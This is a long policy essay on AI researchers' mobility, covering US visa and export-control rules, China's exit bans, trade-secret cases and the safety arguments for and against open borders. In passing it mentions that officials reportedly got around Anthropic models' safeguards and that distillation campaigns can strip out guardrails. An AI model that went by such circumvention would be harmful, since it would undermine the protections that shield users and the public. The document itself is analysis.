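A green card gives permanent residence. Most researchers seeking one have applied from within the United States, through a step called adjustment of status, and kept working while they waited. On May 21, 2026, USCIS told its officers to treat adjustment as "extraordinary discretionary relief". An agency spokesman said that people in the country temporarily would now have to go home to apply unless their situation was exceptional (Samson, 2026, *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom*).

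Lawyers, employers and immigrants protested, and within about two weeks DHS said the memo only restated existing law. Immigration attorneys in Latin Times' *What Trump's New Green Card Guidance Means for Immigrants* (2026) also found the memo less drastic than the announcement, because it leaves the decision to individual officers. On November 5, Luna's *Temporary visa holders may have to leave the US* (2026) still reported stricter rules for temporary visa holders who seek permanent residence. The American Immigration Lawyers Association is challenging two of the administration's policies in court, according to its announcement, *New Lawsuit Challenges Administration Policies Threatening Green Card Applicants with Family Separation*.

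A researcher can't easily plan around a discretionary rule. If an officer insists on an application from abroad, the researcher must leave the country and apply through a consulate. Wang's stay in America ended at this step. Chinese and Indian citizens bear most of the risk, because many of them wait years for a green card under the annual limit per country. The administration's "Gold Card" offers faster approval for $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee, but it might not let them skip the queue, according to Kraus.

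Refusals also happened before the memo. In April 2025 the government denied a green card to Kai Chen, a Canadian who had lived in the United States for 12 years and had worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI. Chen planned to keep working remotely from Vancouver. OpenAI said the application was filed before Chen joined and that there may have been a problem with the paperwork. A filing error would be a much more ordinary explanation, though colleagues presented the case as evidence of a broken system. The rules on China did not target Canadians.

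Chen and Wang both lost the right to live in California and planned to continue their research elsewhere. OpenAI continued to employ Chen, so the United States kept at least some of Chen's work, but Chen lost daily contact with colleagues in the office.

### Deemed exports: what a foreign employee may see

American export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Letting someone read a document, inspect equipment or listen to a technical explanation can count as a release. If sending the technology to China would require a licence, so does releasing it to a Chinese citizen in the United States.

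For export controls, the Commerce Department goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats an engineer who was born in China and became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. People with an American green card do not count as foreign nationals, so a long wait for one prolongs the period in which an AI laboratory may have to keep a researcher away from certain projects.

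The rule applies only to controlled technology. Chip-making know-how is controlled, but most know-how about training or testing language models has not been. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the unpublished weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the largest models to the control list. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the January rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

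The Commerce Department then applied export controls directly to models. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, as Lawfare recounted in October. The effect of such an order on foreign staff depends on what it controls. If the department classes the weights as controlled technology, the deemed-export rule applies to foreign employees who can open the files, even if the order doesn't mention them. An order that only stops customers from using a model doesn't affect staff. Typing questions into a finished model is also different from having its weights, because the rule covers technology and source code but not programs in finished, machine-readable form.

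US export controls do not cover published work or "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists intend to share widely and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Model weights that a company posts for anyone to download count as published. Most university research on alignment or interpretability falls within these exemptions, so a Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley can work on it freely.

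Outside evaluators usually sign a confidentiality agreement to test a model before release, so their work no longer qualifies for the fundamental research exemption from export controls. They need a licence only if the material is controlled, and most of it currently isn't. But if the government were to control unpublished weights or training methods again, teams that examine the internals of the strongest models would have to check each member's nationality, unlike teams that study public models.

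### China's exit rules

Until recently, most rules on AI researchers' movement concerned entry to the United States. In 2026 China began to restrict departures. Some restrictions appear in published regulations, while others are known only from news reports that quote unnamed sources.

China's cabinet, the State Council, released new exit and entry rules in July 2026 that took effect on September 15. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP, reports that the authorities may impose exit bans on citizens who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" or violate the regulations on importing and exporting technology. People who engage in illegal activities abroad may face a ban of six months to three years from the day they return. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*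 (2026), a repost of a Globe and Mail report, cites a slightly narrower description from the state-run newspaper China Daily, in which the bans are for people whose suspected breaches of export or technology-trade law could put the country's industry or technology at risk.

The provisions that AFP and China Daily quote give officials wide discretion, though none mentions AI, particular companies, advance permission or relatives. A researcher who takes a job abroad and uses unpublished methods from a former employer could plausibly fall under a ban on unauthorised technology exports. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that outsiders will learn what the rules mean only when cases appear. Global Times, another state newspaper, said the rules merely streamline existing ones and complained that foreign media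 were spreading alarm.

Exit bans were common before that. The human-rights group Safeguard Defenders counted some 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier. Many of the people affected learned of the ban only when they tried to travel. The figure covers court cases of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how many engineers the state has stopped, but it suggests that officials have an established way to stop them.

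The reported travel approvals are more specific, but the evidence for them is weaker. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had been restricting foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the beginning of the year. In late September it reported that the restrictions had widened. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, says that the restrictions now cover founders of well-known start-ups, and that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need Beijing's permission even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' travel.

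All of this comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. The Globe and Mail repeats the claim about engineers, but it cites a Reuters story that relays Bloomberg, so it isn't independent confirmation. The reports are detailed and consistent, which makes them credible evidence of pressure on a limited number of prominent people, but they don't show that an ordinary researcher at Alibaba needs permission to attend a workshop. The approvals started months before the new rules took effect, so officials must have relied on other powers, or on informal instructions that companies prefer not to refuse.

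### Manus and the sale to Meta

Bloomberg's sources linked the tighter travel rules to Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. The company began in Beijing, attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, and moved its office to Singapore that July. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, for a reported $2 billion, and that the start-up would close its operations in China.

Chinese officials opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, arguing that Manus still depended on Chinese talent and technology. On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, publicly blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The order was awkward because Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and investors had already received their money (Gordon, 2026, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*).

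The commission's order is official, while the exit ban on the company's two co-founders, which concerns researcher mobility most directly, is known from a Financial Times report. The report is plausible because Beijing often stops people from leaving while it investigates them. It predates the September rules by months.

The case probably influences founders more than employees. Manus moved its headquarters out of China, but it still relied on Chinese talent and technology, which gave Beijing grounds to intervene, and its co-founders reportedly still faced an exit ban. Gordon expects that other founders may now start their companies abroad, and Bloomberg's sources likewise thought that ambitious specialists might have to choose early in their careers whether to leave or stay. If they are right, the controls will keep some senior people in China but persuade some younger ones to leave before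 anyone considers them important enough to restrict.

### What other countries offer

China is trying to attract foreign scientists while requiring some of its own to get permission before leaving the country. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young people in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. Almost any equivalent US visa would require a sponsor. China has so far struggled to persuade foreigners to apply, and the visa does not change the working language, censorship or distance from family that may deter them.

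Britain's most attractive offer is the Global Talent visa. An applicant first needs an endorsement from a recognised body such as the Royal Society, and can then work for any employer, or for none. Applications through the science and academic bodies rose from 1,290 in 2020–21 to 6,454 in 2024–25, according to the *Global mobility evidence report 2025* from UKRI, the country's main public research funder. The bodies endorsed 87 percent of the 2024–25 applicants. A candidate for the US H-1B visa with an equally good record could lose the lottery. The government has added a £54 million fund that helps 12 research organisations recruit teams from abroad, a taskforce to attract exceptional people, and AI fellowships.

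At the same time, Britain has tightened its ordinary immigration routes. The general salary threshold for a Skilled Worker visa has risen to £41,700, and the charge on large employers to £1,320 per worker. Graduates of bachelor's and master's programmes will get 18 months to look for work instead of 24. The government also plans to raise the standard wait for permanent settlement to ten years, and the British Academy has asked whether this will apply to holders of the Global Talent visa. British policy therefore favours researchers with a record like Wang's over new graduates who might build one. London's growth as a hub depends on the employers already there as well as on the Global Talent visa.

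Canada tries to attract skilled workers by processing permits quickly and by recruiting people whom the American system turns away. Its Global Talent Stream aims to process work permits for skilled technology workers within two weeks. When Canada offered 10,000 open work permits to H-1B holders in July 2023, applicants filled the quota in about two days. That shows strong interest in having a way out of the United States, although a permit is an inexpensive backup and many applicants may never have intended to move. Singapore's Overseas Networks and Expertise Pass is for a much smaller group. It lasts five years and lets the holder work for several employers, but most applicants must earn at least S$30,000 a month, more than most non-profit safety researchers make.

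### How researchers see visa problems

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports the most often cited survey on this subject, which was sent to 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML and answered by 524. Among respondents living in the United States, 69 percent said that visa and immigration problems facing foreign researchers and students were a serious obstacle to good AI research there. The figure was 44 percent in Britain, 29 percent in Canada, and between 10 and 18 percent in Switzerland, China, Germany and France.

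These answers came from all respondents living in each country, including citizens who had never needed a visa, so the 69 percent is not the share of migrants who had trouble themselves. An American professor could have answered yes because a student was refused a visa. For a closer estimate, Zwetsloot and colleagues looked at respondents whose first degree was from another country. In the United States, 40 percent of this group said that immigration difficulties where they lived were a factor in deciding whether to move, compared with 31 percent in Canada, 21 percent in Britain and 14 percent in Switzerland.

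Only 54 respondents lived in Britain and 22 in Canada, which gives the Canadian figure a margin of error of about 19 points. The gap between the United States and Britain is large enough to be real, but the gap between Britain and Canada may be due to chance.

Kraus calls this a 2021 survey, but the researchers collected the responses in September and October 2019, before the pandemic, the proclamation on Chinese students, the $100,000 fee and the green-card memo. The survey is good evidence that the American system frustrated researchers long before the current changes, but it can't show whether they think the system has become worse since then, or by how much.

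Even so, 58 percent of the respondents living elsewhere said there was at least a 25 percent chance that they would move to the United States within three years, far more than for any other country. In choosing a country, 91 percent said professional opportunities mattered and 47 percent said the ease of immigration did. Many researchers evidently thought American visas were a serious problem but wanted to move to the United States anyway. The country may have become less attractive since the survey, because 66 percent of the respondents also said the political climate mattered.

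Zwetsloot and colleagues summarise a separate survey of people who earned AI doctorates in the United States. Of those who had left the country, a third said the immigration system was highly relevant to their decision, while 58 percent cited job opportunities abroad and 57 percent cited family and friends there.

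## The case for keeping borders open to researchers

The safety argument for loosening these rules differs from the more common argument that a country with more researchers will build better AI. It rests on four claims. First, much of what safety researchers know is tacit, so it moves only when they do. Second, someone who has worked in two countries can explain each side to the other. Third, the field is small enough that every refused visa matters. Fourth, the rules affect students and mid-career staff more than prominent researchers, which leaves fewer people to connect the two sides in the next generation. These claims come from different writers, several of whom did not have AI safety in mind, and some hold up much better than others.

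### Skills that move only with people

Visa limits, export controls and travel scrutiny make researchers hesitate to work abroad. Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, describes the effect in the broadcaster CNA's report *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026): "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Papers and code still cross borders under such rules, but the know-how that people pick up from colleagues mostly does not.

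Conferences are a small example of the benefits of open borders. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include leading companies, made the fullest early case for open borders in AI in *Visa Laws, Policies, and Practices* (2019). The report concedes that accepted papers are available online anyway, but argues that authors should travel because presenting a paper brings them feedback and future collaborators.

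How much of AI safety knowledge is tacit depends on what a newcomer is trying to learn. Nintil's *Scaling tacit knowledge*, an essay by someone who learned mostly from reading, distinguishes between learning a field's content, learning its social context (which laboratories matter, what people are working on now), and learning to do its research. Safety researchers post most of their results online, so a student in Beijing can learn the content without a visa. Social context and research skills, such as running a good evaluation, are harder to learn from papers, so Li's claim is strong for them but weak for content.

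If know-how moves with people, dangerous know-how does too, which is awkward for supporters of openness. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers* complains that graduates of Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon went to Shenzhen "bringing the tacit art of doing research with them".

Supporters who use tacit knowledge to argue for open borders must also claim that the receiving country lacks safety skills more than it lacks building skills. Kraus supports half of this claim by pointing out that China is already close behind the United States and can gain only so much from copying. If Chinese laboratories are further behind on safety than on performance, a researcher who travels there narrows the safety gap more than the performance gap. That is plausible, but Kraus was answering a worry about stolen trade secrets and does not compare the two gaps.

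### People who can explain each side to the other

A researcher who has worked in both Beijing and San Francisco knows what colleagues in each place mean when they call a model "tested", and whom to ask when a claim looks doubtful. Such researchers could help in a dispute over an AI incident, when officials on one side have to decide whether to believe the other. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that international cooperation in general would increase American influence over the rules and habits that develop around risky technologies, and uses AI as its example.

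Moving abroad does not by itself make someone a link between two research communities, though. Ortiga and colleagues studied academics who had moved to Singapore and found that universities there value recognition from the West when deciding on tenure and promotion. That encourages academics to build networks in the United States and Europe rather than in their home countries. A Chinese safety researcher in California faces a similar choice about whose good opinion to seek, and also worries that contact with former classmates in China may look suspicious to an employer or a consular officer.

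Returnees may also lack influence at home. *Indigenization and inclusion in Chinese academia* reports that by 2023 more than 82 percent of the members of China's national academies of sciences and engineering had earned their highest degree at a Chinese university, and that elite returnees were under-represented. But the academies reward long careers across all the sciences, so their membership is a poor guide to influence in a young industry. The returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up may have more influence over AI development than academy members do.

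The go-betweens also come overwhelmingly from one side, at a ratio of 30 to 1 by Ma and Yang's count. Many people can explain American laboratories to Chinese colleagues, but very few Americans can describe a Chinese laboratory from the inside to officials in Washington. Opening the American border further would do little to fix that shortage, which depends much more on whether Americans want to work in China.

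### What a refused visa costs a small field

Based on the 2025 headcount of technical AI safety researchers and the number of NeurIPS authors, losing one researcher removes about 40 times as large a share of technical AI safety as of machine learning as a whole.

A refused visa rarely removes a researcher from the field. Zifan Wang planned to keep working in London, and Kai Chen in Vancouver. The field does lose some months of work and daily contact between colleagues. Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, argues in his letter *High-Skilled Immigration and International Students Are Good For the U.S.* that a researcher turned away from the United States will not have the same effect elsewhere, because established hubs make it easy for talented people to find each other and new hubs take time to become as advanced. Ng was writing about AI in general, but his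 reasoning should apply more strongly to safety, which has fewer hubs.

Visa trouble also keeps people away from meetings, and counts of refused visas miss some of these absences. Partnership on AI reports that over half of the African invitees to the 2018 Black in AI workshop, held at NeurIPS in Montreal, had their visas refused or delayed. Some officials decided that letters of recommendation were fraudulent without checking with the organisers. Organisers of another large conference responded by choosing Ethiopia for 2020. One partner organisation also worried that researchers from the Middle East had stopped applying to American conferences because they expected a refusal. Ng tells of an international student who cancelled a trip to present a paper abroad for fear of being unable to return.

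The case for keeping borders open is weakest for beginners. About 2,000 people are training as safety fellows this year, so the field probably has more newcomers than jobs, and another trainee can often replace one who is refused a visa. Experienced researchers who can supervise them are much harder to replace, but they also have the best chance of getting a visa.

### A mobile elite and an immobile majority

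Li uses "segmentation" to describe a trend in which elite researchers, founders and executives may still have the contacts and money to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and first-time founders move less.

American rules fit this description fairly well. The O-1 visa rewards an established record, small employers would struggle to pay the proposed H-1B fee, and the 2020 proclamation applies to postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers. A Carnegie Endowment working paper on the first Trump administration's policies found that overly broad visa restrictions unduly affected highly skilled Chinese nationals, especially at graduate and doctoral level. The fixed limit on student stays, still a proposal when Kraus wrote about it, has since been published as a rule, though a federal judge paused it on September 14, 2026, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission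 Rule Temporary Pause*.

Many international students rely on Optional Practical Training, which lets them work in the United States for a time after graduating, to pay off the cost of an American degree. Ng points out that ending the program, as some have proposed, would not stop students from wealthy families from coming. Foreign students would still come, but who came would depend more on family income.

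For AI safety, the worry about visa restrictions is their long-term effect. In *China's New Scientific Elite*, Cao and Suttmeier describe young scientists as the link between a country's established researchers and its graduate students, and say these young scientists help maintain the community's norms. The book traces a major break between generations of Chinese scientists to the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966. Visa rules are a far milder shock, but their effects would take about as long to appear. A student who cannot come in 2026 will be missing from the senior ranks in the 2040s, when governments may want someone both sides trust.

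Li's description fits Chinese rules much less well. The travel approvals that Bloomberg reported apply to leading staff and founders, and the reported exit ban in the Manus case fell on its two co-founders. American rules mainly stop people early in their careers, while Chinese rules mainly stop those at the top, so a Chinese researcher may be free of both for only a short time in between. Wang's refusal, on a visa for people of extraordinary ability, suggests that researchers can be stopped even then.

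Students who cannot easily go to America may also go somewhere else. Liu Jiaqi, a sociologist at Singapore Management University, says Chinese students now treat study abroad as risk management and see Singapore as a "lower-risk and high-value alternative". Singapore helps lead joint testing among government institutes and hosted the meeting behind the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, so a student there can meet safety researchers from many countries. But the student is much less likely to get to know the people who run safety teams at OpenAI or Anthropic, whom a go-between would need to know in a crisis involving an American model.

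### When the argument is about competitiveness

Competitiveness arguments are meant to show that a country will produce more or better AI, while safety arguments are meant to show that AI will be less likely to cause serious harm. One way to tell them apart is to suppose that none of the researchers works on safety and check whether the argument still holds.

Ng's letter is about American competitiveness and never mentions safety. Kraus warns that repelling foreign experts would endanger American leadership in AI, and with it the country's economic and military strength. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, calls openness the American system's competitive edge and argues that limits on access may hurt the United States more than China. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) describes renewed immigration of technical talent as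 the most important way to keep US technology leadership.

Damien Ma, co-author of the Carnegie China study, called in November 2026 for the United States to lift the 2020 proclamation. A month earlier, Ma gave a talk on AI researchers for the National Committee on US-China Relations, titled *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition*. Academic research on American talent policy also mostly interprets it in terms of economic competitiveness and innovation, according to *大国竞争下美国科技人才政策的重塑及其影响* (2026), an article from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

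A larger AI workforce would not automatically make AI safer, even if these writers are right about American output. Olson counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four leading companies. If easier visas brought those companies another 1,000 people in the same proportions, about 34 would work on safety and 966 on everything else. Those 34 could still do a great deal of good, since other companies can use the safety methods they publish. But the other 966 would help build more powerful models sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. Ng considers slower innovation a drawback of keeping talent apart, though someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would consider it a benefit.

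Supporters could fill this gap in their argument by claiming that the world is safer if the United States leads, because American companies take more care or because a country with a secure lead can slow down without losing it. Evidence on immigration cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how governments and companies behave.

Partnership on AI argues that wider participation "generates safer, more effective, and socially responsible products" because people from different countries notice problems that a uniform team would miss. This is a good reason to expect products that work for more of their users. It has less to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon or deceive its testers, though a team less prone to groupthink might catch those problems too.

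Of the four claims in the safety case, the one about go-betweens has the least to do with output, because a country can build excellent AI without anyone who understands its rival. Tacit knowledge and scarcity are reasons to admit chip designers as much as safety researchers, and they affect safety only when the person who moves does safety work or adopts safety habits. The effect on students can matter for both output and safety, depending on what the students would have gone on to do.

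Ng also argues that governments should treat people decently, a reason for openness that depends on neither safety nor competitiveness. Many international students now live in fear that officials will cancel their visas arbitrarily. Cheng (2024), a China-born scientist, describes feeling uncomfortable when an audience member at a panel in America compared foreign students to water from a spigot that must stay open. A researcher might want open borders and still object to being valued as a national resource.

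### A narrower case for openness

The best reply to all this starts with Kraus's remark that talented people will exist whatever American immigration policy is, and the question is where they should live and work. Kraus means where they would best serve American interests, but the same question applies to safety. A Chinese graduate denied an American visa will probably still work on AI. If the graduate instead joins a laboratory with fewer safety colleagues and weaker testing, the refusal has made safety slightly worse, even if the graduate never intended to study it. The size of the effect depends on whether researchers keep the habits they learned at one employer when they move to the next.

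This reply supports admitting people for long stays in places with strong safety teams, but it does not require every border to be open. It makes Ma's target sensible, because the proclamation blocks long study and exchange visits. It also fits Partnership on AI's proposal that officials refuse a visa on security grounds only when they have evidence of a specific and credible threat, and never because of nationality.

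Supporters of openness also have to say which work should stay closed. In *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, Wagner and Simon (2026) propose that scientists sort collaborations by level of risk, with the highest level ruled out on security grounds. Scientists could then monitor themselves and stop treating every project with China as suspect. Wagner and Simon offer the scheme as a starting point for discussion among professional societies, research security officers and government.

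On such a scale, interpretability research on public models would presumably rank low, and work with unreleased weights would rank high. Tests for dangerous capabilities would be the hardest to place, because evaluators learn to draw out abilities that a model's developers tried to suppress, and the same skill would help someone misuse the model. That skill is also among the hardest safety skills to learn from a report.

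## The case for restricting movement on security grounds

Like an evaluator's skills, knowledge of how a leading laboratory builds its models could help a rival. The case for limiting whom laboratories hire, what staff may see and where they may travel runs roughly as follows:

1. The most valuable methods at the leading laboratories are unpublished, and few people know them.
2. Those people can carry the methods to a rival.
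3. When a rival catches up, the leader has less time to make its systems safe.
4. So limits on hiring, access and travel can serve safety as well as national advantage.

Most officials and analysts who want to restrict researchers' movement care about national advantage, and they argue only that secrets exist and that people can steal them. This becomes an argument about safety only if losing secrets also reduces the time a company has for testing. A company with a six-month lead can spend three months testing a model and still release it first. If former employees help a rival cut the lead to one month, the same tests would put the company behind, and its managers would be tempted to shorten them. Protecting the company's secrets improves safety only if it would use its lead for testing rather than for building a stronger model.

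Even without a race, theft could also do harm if the thief copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards. American officials have come closest to making this safety argument. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can strip out guardrails. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the Commerce Department's June order against those models came after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards. Both actions concerned access to models, not employees who leave.

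### What laboratories hide, and from whom

OpenAI's precautions suggest that it has unpublished methods it considers worth stealing. Futurism, retelling a Financial Times report, says the company installed fingerprint locks and adopted "information tenting" after saying that Chinese rivals had targeted it. Information tenting limits how many employees may see or discuss sensitive work such as new algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic have also recruited from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, Constantin reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). Lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say secrecy matters more in AI because other intellectual-property law gives the technology little protection.

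Tenting restricts access by project, so a Chinese citizen and an American outside the tent face the same limits. Screening is more likely to affect nationalities unequally. Voice of America's *Silicon Valley steps up screening on Chinese employees to counter espionage* describes an earlier tightening of checks on staff and applicants at several technology companies, including OpenAI. Experts in the article said the checks were necessary to counter Chinese espionage.

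A contributor to the law and policy site Just Security proposes a middle course based on export-control practice. Each laboratory would log access to its controlled information and vet the people who need it, considering how much they could see and how likely they were to pass it on. Most employees would never need access. The proposal draws partly on American arms-export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar access to defence articles.

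### Washington's version

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid behind proxy services called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They call this extraction, known as distillation, the "core" of the companies' strategy and say it makes development significantly faster.

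The claim about speed supports the premise that copying makes the race closer. But if distillation is the core of the strategy, hiring cannot be, and none of the agencies' three immediate recommendations concerns staff. The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with one another.

Some of the advisory's dates also cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after mid-2025, and R1 was released in January 2025. The broader accusation has other support. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of the six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of opening over 24,000 fake accounts and sending more than 16 million queries to its Claude models, according to another article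 on Just Security. When the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

In Congress, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks have demanded answers from AI companies about employees with ties to China who could access advanced technology, according to AInauten's *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*. Another group of senators, including Tom Cotton, Mike Lee and James Risch, wants to keep Chinese citizens out of the US national laboratories, where about 3,200 received clearance in the 2024 fiscal year. According to the Indian news site NewKerala (2026), these senators argue that vetting is insufficient because Chinese security law obliges citizens to support the country's intelligence work and Beijing intimidates people abroad.

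The argument from coercion is serious because it does not depend on researchers being disloyal. An honest person with parents in Shanghai might give in to a threat against them, and no background check could predict it. But citizenship is a poor way to identify the people exposed to such threats. A ban on Chinese citizens would admit a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai, who could be threatened in the same way, and exclude a Chinese citizen whose close family has moved to California, who is much less exposed.

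### Beijing's version

The Chinese government is concerned about losing AI staff to American companies. Meta reportedly offered researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba signing bonuses of $100 million, and Chinese firms were losing senior staff to American laboratories, according to PixelMind AI (2026), a news digest summarising a Bloomberg report from May. The government responded by extending travel limits to leading AI staff at private firms. It had previously kept these limits for nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies. Officials reportedly choose whom to restrict by strategic value, regardless of seniority.

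The published justification for the September exit rules is "industrial and technological security". The provisions quoted in the press name no industry, but Prior (2026) writes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that the rules are aimed at specialists in batteries, rare earths and AI. On that reading, Beijing restricts AI researchers and battery engineers for much the same reason: their departure would give a competitor an industrial advantage. The rules are not meant to prevent harm from AI.

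Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University quoted by Prior, thinks the rules stem from deep concern about a weak economy and money leaving the country. If he is right, the security language is partly a cover. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects limits on skilled workers to hurt China more than limits on capital, because a company cannot easily replace an engineer "who cannot board a plane".

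The two governments' restrictions also work against each other. If safety depends on American companies having a long lead, China's exit rules make the world less safe, since they keep skilled people out of the leading laboratories. Someone who wanted slower AI progress everywhere could welcome both sets of rules. Neither government argues for a general slowdown, because each wants to win.

### Secrets that moved with employees

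The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that time, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another, telling investors that the new company could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Ding later applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing power.

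In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, presented the verdict as proof of theft on behalf of the Chinese government in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, though the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters's *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge saw no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer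 Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year. In October the United States nevertheless sanctioned Ding's start-up and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

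The case is strong evidence that an insider can take valuable material for most of a year, but weak evidence that a rival gained from it. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Because Ding took written material, closer monitoring of file transfers might have caught the thefts. Screening at hiring probably would not have, because prosecutors say the thefts began three years later, when a Chinese company was courting Ding.

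Other prominent disputes do not involve China as the destination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued another American company, OpenAI, over Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer and Chinese national whom it accused of taking secrets about its Grok chatbot. The judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. Apple alleges that at least 11 more of its former employees kept or used its confidential information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*, but no court has yet established that. Prosecutors have also accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. When they asked a judge to keep the engineer in custody, the foreign ties they cited were to Saudi Arabia, according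 to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The trial is due to begin in January.

The xAI ruling matters most for know-how that nobody has written down. The judge held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), and colleagues pass on tacit knowledge in such conversations. Trade-secret law therefore catches people who copy files much more readily than people who remember what worked, and anyone who wants to stop people from sharing what they remember has to restrict jobs or travel. Court records understate both kinds of leak, because remembered knowledge may leave nothing to find on a laptop and copying appears only if an employer noticed and reported it. However, none of these cases shows that an employee's knowledge helped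 a Chinese laboratory build a frontier model sooner.

### Leaks that need no traveller

Restricting researchers' movement achieves little if the same knowledge gets out another way. Researchers publish papers, Chinese companies can query American models through false accounts, and hackers can break in. Security assessments reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). RAND intended Level 3 to withstand criminal groups and insiders, who are easier to stop than a determined state. China also needs foreign training less than it did. Hoover Institution researchers who studied DeepSeek's staff concluded that visa curbs or export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap (Hsiao, 2026, *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens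 its homegrown pipeline*).

Supporters of restriction can reply that these routes transfer different knowledge. A model's answers show what it can do, but they reveal little about how engineers keep thousands of chips working through a long training run or which promising experiments failed. People who worked on the model know both. If companies get better at blocking distillation, as Kratsios expects, a rival will have more reason to hire those people.

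This reply applies well to the small group who know a laboratory's unpublished training methods, but not to a doctoral student who studies public models or to most people who come for a conference.

### The cost of suspecting a nationality

Most Chinese-origin researchers in the United States stay there, as 87 of the 100 in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up did. A single departure can do great damage, but leaving is legal and usually involves no theft, so the share of researchers who steal must be far smaller than the share who go home.

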